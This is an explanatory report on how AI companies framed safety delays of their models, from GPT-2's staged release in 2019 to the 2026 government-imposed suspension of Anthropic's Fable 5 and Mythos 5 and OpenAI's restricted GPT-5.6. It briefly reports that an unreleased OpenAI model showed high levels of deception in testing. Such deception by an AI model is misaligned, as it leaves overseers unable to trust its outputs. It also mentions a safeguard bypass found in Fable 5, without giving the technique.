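# How AI company staff publicly describe safety delays imposed on their models

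## What an imposed delay is and what framing means

AI companies sometimes hold back a finished model, or withdraw one that customers already use, because someone fears it could cause harm. The company may make this decision itself, or a government may request or order it. Executives and staff then have to explain the delay to customers and the public, and they do not always explain it in the same terms.

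In 2026, OpenAI explained two model delays quite differently within about three months. In June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a short list of customers because the US government had asked it to. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said that such a government access process should not become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from people who needed them. In September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI thus presented the government's delay as a loss to users and its own as a matter of meeting a standard. However, the models and the reasons for delaying them differed, so these two remarks alone cannot show that OpenAI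 describes its own caution differently from the government's as a rule.

### Chosen, requested and ordered delays

An imposed delay is a postponement, restriction or withdrawal of a model that a government orders or requests. A chosen delay is a postponement or restriction that the developer decides on itself. Either can take the form of a staged release or a limited preview. In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and watches for harm between the steps. In a limited preview, it gives early access to a few named organisations. An outsider who knows only which customers have access can't tell whether the developer or a government wanted the restriction.

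A government order is a nearly clear case of an imposed delay. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received an export control directive, which is a US government order limiting which foreign persons may receive a technology, even inside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred only foreign nationals from accessing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government therefore imposed the restriction and Anthropic decided how widely to apply it, although the order took effect immediately and left the company little room to do anything else that evening.

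Requests are much harder to classify as imposed or voluntary, as GPT-5.6 shows. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Formally, the company could refuse, because an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. When a source told reporters that OpenAI had received a "green light" for the full launch, a White House official disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026) noted the contrast with Anthropic's in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

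In practice it looked much less voluntary. OpenAI sent officials the names of customers, and officials sent back their views. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, ran further tests before the wider release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. All this happened within weeks of the order to Anthropic, which any company's lawyers would have had in mind when the White House called. In Roytburg and Nolan's article, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who now criticizes it, said in effect that the country had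 been running an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

Whether the delay was voluntary depends on what the administration would have done if OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not refuse. Both sides' descriptions are of little help because both had a motive to call the arrangement voluntary. The president's own order rules out licensing, and OpenAI wanted the arrangement to be temporary. It still makes sense to count requested delays as imposed, because a company can name someone else as the cause of a requested delay, which it can't do when explaining its own decision. In a study of what companies say, that difference matters more than the legal form.

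Chosen delays have a similar but smaller problem. The September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra became public a day before AI executives were due to meet the president. The Associated Press reported that technology companies were facing new pressure at the time over the misuse of their models. Nobody has reported a government request in that case, but the company may still have felt pressure.

| Start | Model | Who imposed the delay | Length |
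|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI (chosen) | About nine months, in stages |
| 12 July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone can download | OpenAI (chosen) | 24 days, after an earlier postponement |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic (chosen) | About two months, until a safer version came out |
| 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department (ordered) | 19 days; some partners got clearance for Mythos 5 after 14 |
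| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | White House offices (requested) | 13 days |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (chosen) | 27 days |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI (chosen) | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days |

The lengths of these delays are approximate. For Fable 5, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counted 18 days up to the evening when the controls ended, but customers got the model back a day later. The delay for Mythos 5 could also be counted to an earlier date, 26 June, when the Commerce Department cleared it for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The count for GPT-6 Astra starts with Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and ends with the release that OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026). But OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts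 of the model's development as well as its release, and outsiders can't date the delays in development.

GPT-6.1 Astra hardly fits the column. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. The next Astra model to reach customers was GPT-6.2, on 17 November, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, named GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor, with no 6.1 in between. A reporter who chooses either "delayed" or "shelved" is already starting to frame the event, because "delayed" suggests that the model is still coming and "shelved" suggests that it failed.

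### What it is to frame a delay

The usual definition of framing comes from Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). The selection promotes a particular view of the matter through four functions: defining the problem, diagnosing its cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy.

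Suppose a government has held back a new model for a month, and the developer's spokeswoman is talking to the press. She defines the problem by saying, "Hospitals that were ready to use this model now have to wait." She then names a cause, saying, "They are waiting because two agencies cannot agree on who should test it." She makes a judgement when she says, "It is wrong to keep a finished tool from doctors over a fault that nobody has shown us." Finally, she proposes a remedy, saying, "Publish the test and set a date, and we will meet both."

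All of those sentences, though invented, might be true. A safety researcher might say, also truthfully, that the model will write working attack code for a patient user, that its training left that ability in, that releasing it in this state would be reckless, and that two more weeks of testing should show whether the fix holds. The spokeswoman has used an obstacle frame, which describes a delay mainly as a burden that officials impose on users and progress. The researcher has used a risk-management frame, which describes a delay mainly as time spent finding and reducing a stated danger. The spokeswoman's last sentence could also express a third position, the procedural objection, whose holders accept that a government may delay a model but object to how it did so.

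Entman allowed that a single sentence may perform several of the four functions, and that a frame need not include them all. When OpenAI wrote in June that the access process "keeps the best tools from users", it both defined a problem and passed judgement on it. Later in the same post, it said that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release, which is a risk-management argument. Assigning the whole post to one category would leave out part of its framing.

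Entman's best-known example of how wording affects choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each would save 200 on average, and 72 percent of the subjects chose the certain one. When the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths (400 people die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do), only 22 percent chose the certain one.

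Those numbers shouldn't be applied to statements about AI models, because Kahneman and Tversky gave both groups the same facts in different words, whereas a company that talks about hospitals and a company that talks about attack code are presenting different facts. Survey work by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock, which Entman also discusses, is a closer parallel. A majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. This parallel is also limited, because most respondents took the considerations they used from the question, while people who already hold firm views on OpenAI or Washington bring their own. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced readers.

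### Trust in what?

If wording does have an effect, it could change three separate kinds of trust: trust in the restriction, in the company that built the model, and in the government that delayed it. Trust in the restriction is the belief that a safety limit is warranted and works. Pollsters who ask people whether they "trust AI safety measures" will measure some mixture of all three.

Anthropic's response to the June order shows how one text can affect a reader's views of the company, the government and the restriction in different ways. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. It said none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets round the safeguards very broadly. A reader who believes this will think better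 of the company. Anthropic then wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process, but that this action did not meet that standard. That is a reason to trust the government less, at least in this case, but not to deny it the power to block deployments. The company also said that the weakness behind the order was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. If so, the shutdown was unwarranted and would have done little to hinder an attacker who could use a rival's model.

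Anthropic also admitted in the statement that it suspected no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Readers may trust a company more for saying so, but trust safeguards in general less. The September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra could have a similarly mixed effect. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain told the press the model had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception. A reader might well conclude both that the restriction was right and that the company that trained such a model needs watching. These are inferences readers could draw, and people do not always draw them.

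### Who is speaking

"The company said" can refer to several kinds of speaker, whose statements differ in value as evidence. An official post is the best evidence of the position a company wants to hold in public, but poor evidence of what any employee thinks. Official posts usually serve other purposes too. OpenAI used its June post to announce the government's request, publish benchmark results, compare its model with Anthropic's and list prices.

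A leaked memo may be only slightly more candid than a public statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a June memo that the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". The Information, a technology news site, obtained the memo, and Axios repeated the line. The next day OpenAI publicly said much the same thing. The head of a company that reporters watch this closely must expect a memo to all staff to leak, and presumably writes it accordingly. The public also sees only the sentences journalists choose to print.

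Other statements come from named people who speak, or appear to speak, for themselves. Altman announced the delay of the open-weight model in July 2025 on his personal account, all in lower case, and added that "we are not yet sure how long it will take us", as PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported. Because he is the chief executive, his post states company policy despite its informal style. An engineer's remark commits the company to much less, and it can come before an official statement. Members of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference in August 2026 that the company was slowing down its testing, and Axios noted that OpenAI's own blog post about it followed later that week.

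Anonymous remarks are the hardest to weigh. The news article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's thinking, who said of the GPT-5.6 delay that the company "is not happy about this". The remark is blunter than anything in the official post. It may be what a frustrated employee really thought, or a press officer may have wanted it in print without a name attached. Sometimes readers can't even tell which side a source is on. The person who told Axios that the government had stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" abilities, and not because of a new desire for control, could have worked for either OpenAI or the government.

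All of these speakers have reasons to word their statements carefully. They have customers to keep, and Anthropic's June statement ends with an apology to them. They also have to obey an order while leaving room to contest it, which is why the same statement says both "We are complying" and "we disagree". And they will have to deal with the same officials again. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the informal system had no published criteria and no appeal, so a company that offends the Commerce Department over one model may have more trouble launching the next. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic, which had called the order a misunderstanding 18 days earlier, thanked its users for their patience and "everyone who worked with us on redeploying the models", as Axios reported. Anthropic may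 have changed its mind about the order or may only have been polite.

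## GPT-2 in 2019: OpenAI explains why it is holding back its own model

OpenAI chose to delay GPT-2, and nobody has reported that any government asked it to. The episode matters to the history of imposed delays because companies and their critics have drawn on it ever since. OpenAI began using the term "staged release" that year. Critics began to say that a developer who warns the public about its own model is really advertising it, and they have raised the same suspicion about later delays, both chosen and imposed.

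GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI, then a non-profit research institute, trained it on eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could write several coherent paragraphs. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), the researchers admitted that a good sample usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, but in early 2019 few people outside the field had seen a machine write a page that made sense.

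### From one small model to the full release

In its February post, OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The uses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, and the mass production of abuse, spam and phishing messages. It also withheld the training code and the dataset, but released a smaller version with about a twelfth of the full model's parameters (the numbers set during training).

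OpenAI expressed more doubt than is usual in a company announcement. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, and argued that withholding the model would only limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to talk. It also quoted its 2018 charter, which predicted that safety concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This fits the risk-management frame, but OpenAI mostly described harm it imagined people might do with such models. The closest it came to demonstrating that harm was a version that wrote product reviews with a chosen star rating.

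In the post, OpenAI did not promise to release the full model later, only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first called its approach a "staged release" in a May update, when it published the second model. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. By November, OpenAI was referring to "our original staged release plan". It may have had such a plan from the start without announcing it, but publicly it first withheld the model and only later presented this as part of a staged release. Its later accounts give little sign of that change.

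| Date in 2019 | Size of the model released | OpenAI's main reasons for releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Researchers could experiment with it while the larger models stayed private |
| May | 355 million | Its misuse risk was well below the full model's, and many others could already train one like it |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI had seen little misuse, and had learned from its partners and from useful applications |
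| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the 774-million model's, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so older articles give different numbers for the same models. The August date comes from OpenAI's six-month follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019), and the November date comes from Nagel's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019).

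While the smaller models circulated, OpenAI worked with four research partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI's terms affected how independent their findings could be. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), partners had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and get written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. A later Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), proposed that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it over unflattering results.

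### The phrase "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI did not use the words "too dangerous" in its February announcement or in its posts of May, August and November. The phrase came from headlines such as WIRED's *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public* and TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. The BBC's headline, *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* (Lee, 2019), was closer to OpenAI's wording, but it applied "malicious" to the AI itself. OpenAI had used the word for applications, meaning things that people might do with the model.

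The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called the "too dangerous" headline "overwrought" in an essay about her own earlier experience with a text generator. The headline presented OpenAI's doubt as a conclusion. The Next Web reported that OpenAI said it had not meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 to be dangerous. It was not completely sure the model was safe, and it worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

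The Next Web nevertheless put part of the blame on OpenAI. The company had emailed selected journalists under embargo before the announcement. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models, and reporters, not surprisingly, conflated the two. Although OpenAI did not write the phrase, that criticism seems fair, because most people who hear that a laboratory is keeping its model private for fear of malicious use will conclude that the model is dangerous, whatever caveats come with the news.

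### What OpenAI reported after nine months

The main evidence on whether GPT-2 could deceive people came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. In an early experiment, a person picked out some of the model's better news stories, and 72 percent of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote in August that research of this kind made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

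Kreps and McCain then tested stories that no person had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, using the first sentence of one New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a story and gave it separate ratings from 1 to 4 for how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

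The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible, though one objected that the text described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but none mentioned that a machine might have written the text.

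In November OpenAI reported that these results made it "more inclined to release" the full model, since the gain over the previous size seemed low. That argument works only because the 774-million model was already public. The full model scored 0.84 of a point higher than the 355-million model, more than four times its gain over the 774-million one. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it could release a whole series without ever finding a large gain. The study was also much narrower than the decision it supported. It covered one news event, and its respondents were better educated and more Democratic than Americans in general. Kreps and McCain also tested the models one after another, so each had different readers at a different time. The credibility of a news story is also weak evidence about spam or impersonation, which were on OpenAI's list too.

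OpenAI's findings on detection were less reassuring. A simple classifier identified the smallest model's text with 88 percent accuracy but the largest model's with only 74 percent. A stronger one, which OpenAI built on another language model, reached about 95 percent on text from the full GPT-2. The company did not think this was high enough for a detector to work alone, and had estimated in August that a usable system would need 99.9 percent or better. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human writing, a website with a million human-written posts a day will have 50,000 of them labeled as machine-generated.

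OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of misusing GPT-2, a small number of explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. The talk had declined by the middle of May. They attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest its staff were watching for. They also acknowledged that they could not see what states or skilled criminal groups were doing, and that several governments had experimented with the model.

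The Middlebury researchers had meanwhile shown that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, after which it produced propaganda in the style of each. OpenAI could therefore say that people could misuse the model but that it had not seen them do so. The lack of observed misuse does not show whether the delay was needed. The full model stayed private for the whole period, so the same result would be expected whether GPT-2 was harmless or the caution had worked.

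### Publicity and closed science

Researchers began attacking the decision on the day of the announcement, and their longest-lasting accusation was that OpenAI wanted publicity. Zachary Lipton (2019) reports in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* that Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused the laboratory of using danger as clickbait. Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, complained on Twitter that journalists had got early access while no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked in a post he marked as trolling that perhaps people should stop making babies, since every new human might spread fake news.

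Lipton, who worked on machine learning himself, was more careful. He found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were worried, and he had considered machine-written text a real risk since 2015, when he trained networks to imitate individual product reviewers. But he noted that the major news stories had coincided with OpenAI's post, and he thought the laboratory had a history of using its blog to win attention for immature work. Whatever OpenAI's motives, he could not see what it achieved by withholding GPT-2, since tens of other laboratories might make the same sort of advance within a month or two.

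OpenAI gave journalists early access, which is good evidence that it wanted coverage but much weaker evidence that its concern was insincere. An organisation hoping to start a public debate about publishing AI research would also have briefed reporters.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the fullest case for openness in *OpenAI*, an open letter in The Gradient asking the company to publish GPT-2. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that restricting access is the only defence against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows what they can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that pictures could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because people have learned to doubt them. On this view, OpenAI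 should have spread knowledge of GPT-2 as widely as possible.

Zhang also thought secrecy would harm research, because scientists make fast progress when they can build on each other's code, and they need the code to check extraordinary claims. He granted that nobody would doubt this result, but only because OpenAI had earned a reputation by publishing its earlier work. He thought less honest laboratories might copy its secrecy. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date.

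His argument from awareness is complicated by the alarmed headlines, from which far more people probably learned about machine-written text than would have from a code release. His argument from replication is harder to answer, and OpenAI partly conceded it by sharing the larger models with outside researchers, starting in May.

Some people who argued for release also thought the risk was real. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had told The Verge that people could now fill the web with plausible prose and "drown out all other speech". Yet in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he made a case for releasing the model because he felt that side had not had enough thoughtful input, though he declined to say which answer was right.

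### Practising before it was necessary

OpenAI's defenders replied that critics were judging the decision by the wrong standard. OpenAI's post had predicted that researchers would "eventually need to tackle the issue of publication norms", as researchers in biotechnology and computer security already had. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told critics on Twitter that part of the idea was "to have this conversation so we can figure out better approaches". If that was the purpose, it made sense to start with a model that could do little harm.

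Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued this at length in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang. He called GPT-2 "a good toy example" and wanted the field to build its expectations on "lower-consequence examples" before harder ones arrived. He still thought the model could do harm, because it could produce endless short comments in support of any cause and so create an appearance of public agreement at almost no cost. In his view, knowing that such comments could be fake would be a poor defence, because people rely on written words far more than on pictures, and a forum full of convincing fake users is useless even to people who know they are there.

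Zelikman expected someone to publish an equivalent model within months whatever OpenAI did, and he admitted that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from misuse could easily build their own. He still thought it was worth giving lawmakers more time. He also answered the complaint that GPT-2 was nothing new. Its design resembled that of earlier models, but it scored 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, where lower is better and the previous best was 99.

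He quoted Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI employee, who was less certain about the drawbacks of withholding GPT-2 than OpenAI had been in its official posts. Cammarata said "It makes me sad" to think of the tinkerers who could have built new applications on the model. He had seen colleagues and others who leaned towards release soften their views after thinking about the safety concerns, and he believed that OpenAI had "handled things the responsible way so far".

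The defence holds up even if GPT-2 was harmless, because a safety drill can be useful without a real emergency. But people in a drill usually know it is one, and most of the public heard about this one as a report of a dangerous machine. When no disaster followed, they had some reason to discount the next warning. OpenAI had used the word "experiment" several times in its announcement, without much effect on the coverage.

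Other developers took up the practice, at least for a while. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages, and Hugging Face kept some models private. By August, though, Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still holding back. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report, wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some experts still recommended staged release. She also described how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the model's weights (its trained parameters) 12 days later.

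### Two replications

Students soon tested OpenAI's assumption that others could copy the model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a model of GPT-2's full size and planned to publish it. He had used publicly described methods, and the training took about a week on powerful rented hardware. After talking to other researchers, he decided not to publish the model.

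OpenAI helped Leahy test his model, which turned out to be poor. It scored 109 on LAMBADA, worse than the best system before GPT-2. In *Addendum*, a postscript to his explanation, Leahy wrote that he had acted rashly and "got cold feet once I realized what I was sitting on". He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still kept it private, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because publishing it would "undermine my overall message either way".

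Leahy had no obligation to OpenAI, so his decision to withhold his model is some of the best evidence that the proposed norm could persuade outsiders. By his own estimate, the model was weaker than what was already public, so withholding it served almost entirely to set an example.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University chose to publish a model similar to the full GPT-2 in August, in part to show that it was feasible. They called their post "We replicated GPT-2 because you can too". Online commenters put the cost of computing at about $50,000, which a government could easily afford, and some took the low cost as proof that OpenAI's caution had been marketing.

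Solaiman and colleagues conceded in November that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could rebuild the model. The last stage of the delay can therefore have protected the public very little. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its timetable to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

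### How people have judged it since

In 2024, Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, reconsidered the decision in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He compared forecasting the risks of AI to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but hopelessly wrong about when. Simon Willison, a software developer, added that anyone could by then train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

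When asked in February 2025 about releasing model weights, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025). He did not mention GPT-2, and he noted that not everyone at OpenAI agreed. By early March, OpenAI had published *How we think about safety and alignment*, which gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. It attributed this caution to an old belief that artificial general intelligence, an AI able to match people at all cognitive work, would arrive in a sudden jump. The company now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release systems and learn from their use.

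Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, publicly disputed this history. He said the 2019 release was "100% consistent" with the company's current approach, since OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared what it learned (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He wrote that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He suspected that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would require staff to have "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before delaying anything.

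The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. In February 2019 OpenAI wrote about spam, impersonation and fake news, and did not mention a sudden arrival of general intelligence. It did present the decision as practice for harder cases, which gives the 2025 account some basis, but a developer can practise for gradual change too. Brundage has a stake in this, as a co-author of both the announcement and the final report. His account is also tidier than the February post supports, because OpenAI had not yet promised an incremental release when it first withheld the model.

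In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, published on thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treated the decision as a mistake but saw a greater danger in people learning the wrong lesson from it. He warned that anyone who concluded merely that OpenAI had "looked silly", without working out why the decision was a mistake, would respond too late when a model really was dangerous.

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, users of technology forums brought up the GPT-2 coverage. Some listed GPT-2 among the times AI companies had frightened people over nothing. One objected that the two cases were not equivalent, because OpenAI had only declined to publish the full model's weights and had later published them.

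## June and July 2026: two delays imposed by the US government and what staff said

Anthropic had chosen to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, but by the end of April 2026 the White House also wanted a say in who could use it. In June, Anthropic switched off two newer models because of a government order, and OpenAI withheld a third from most of its customers at the government's request. People at both companies discussed these events in official posts, at a staff meeting, in internal messages and on social media, and what they said depended a good deal on the audience.

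| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | The Wall Street Journal reports that the White House opposes wider access to Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The export control directive reaches Anthropic, which switches off both models for everyone |
| 24 and 25 June | Sam Altman tells OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 will begin with a limited preview |
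| 26 June | OpenAI starts the preview; the government clears Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The April request about Mythos

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. The company then planned to add about 70 more, for roughly 120 in all. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan. Officials seem to have worried that the model's abilities might reach the wrong people and that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve more customers and the US government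 at once, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic declined to comment, but Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quoted a company spokesperson. "Compute is not a constraint," the spokesperson said, adding that the company was having "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more parties. In the passages Axios printed, the spokesperson disputed the worry about computing power but did not address the one about misuse.

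This reply was polite even though Anthropic was fighting the government in court. The company was challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over the military's use of Claude. The day before Axios published the statement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. But other agencies were already testing Mythos, and the White House was looking for a way to bring Anthropic back into government work, so the company had something to gain by staying polite.

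The request meant that the delay was now partly imposed. Anthropic had set the limit itself, but by late April it wanted to loosen it and the White House wanted to keep it. Transformer noted that no law gave officials the power to insist. Anthropic could in theory have ignored them, but that would have made a bad relationship worse. Accounts differ on how far it complied. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, later recorded a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and that this had led to the order in June.

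### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government's directive arrived on Friday at 5:21 pm Washington time. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* reports that executives had less than 90 minutes to take the models down.

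Anthropic published its statement the same day, telling customers that the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter contained no specifics about the reason, so Anthropic was still partly guessing at it when it withdrew its best models. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but said they had offered only "verbal evidence" of it. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

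Much of the statement defends the safeguards. Anthropic called its approach "defense in depth", which meant ensuring that any bypass was either narrow or took a lot of resources to find, and watching for the ones that succeeded. As evidence of its caution, the company mentioned that many users had complained that the safeguards blocked too much. It had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to study bypasses, a change that it said "carries real costs". Anthropic presumably wanted readers to conclude that it had been making sacrifices for safety well before the government stepped in.

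Anthropic discusses the government's conduct only near the end of the statement. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass, and predicted that the same standard, applied to every developer, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This comes close to the obstacle frame, since it judges the order by how its standard would affect the whole industry. The procedural objection follows in the next paragraph, where Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but criticizes how it used that power.

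Anthropic ended its statement by calling the affair "a misunderstanding" and repeated the phrase on X, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The word implies that officials had their facts wrong and would relent once corrected. Anthropic was not accusing anyone of malice with this word, but Kahn found that some observers saw the order as further punishment for the quarrel with the Pentagon, which Anthropic's statement doesn't mention.

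### The request that may have come first

Anthropic's statement gives the impression that the order came without warning. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, gave a different account in a post that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on thezvi. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government found the bypass, and the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that "Dario refused" and that officials reluctantly issued the order only after that.

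Sacks no longer held the post and was relaying conversations with people inside and outside the government. Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

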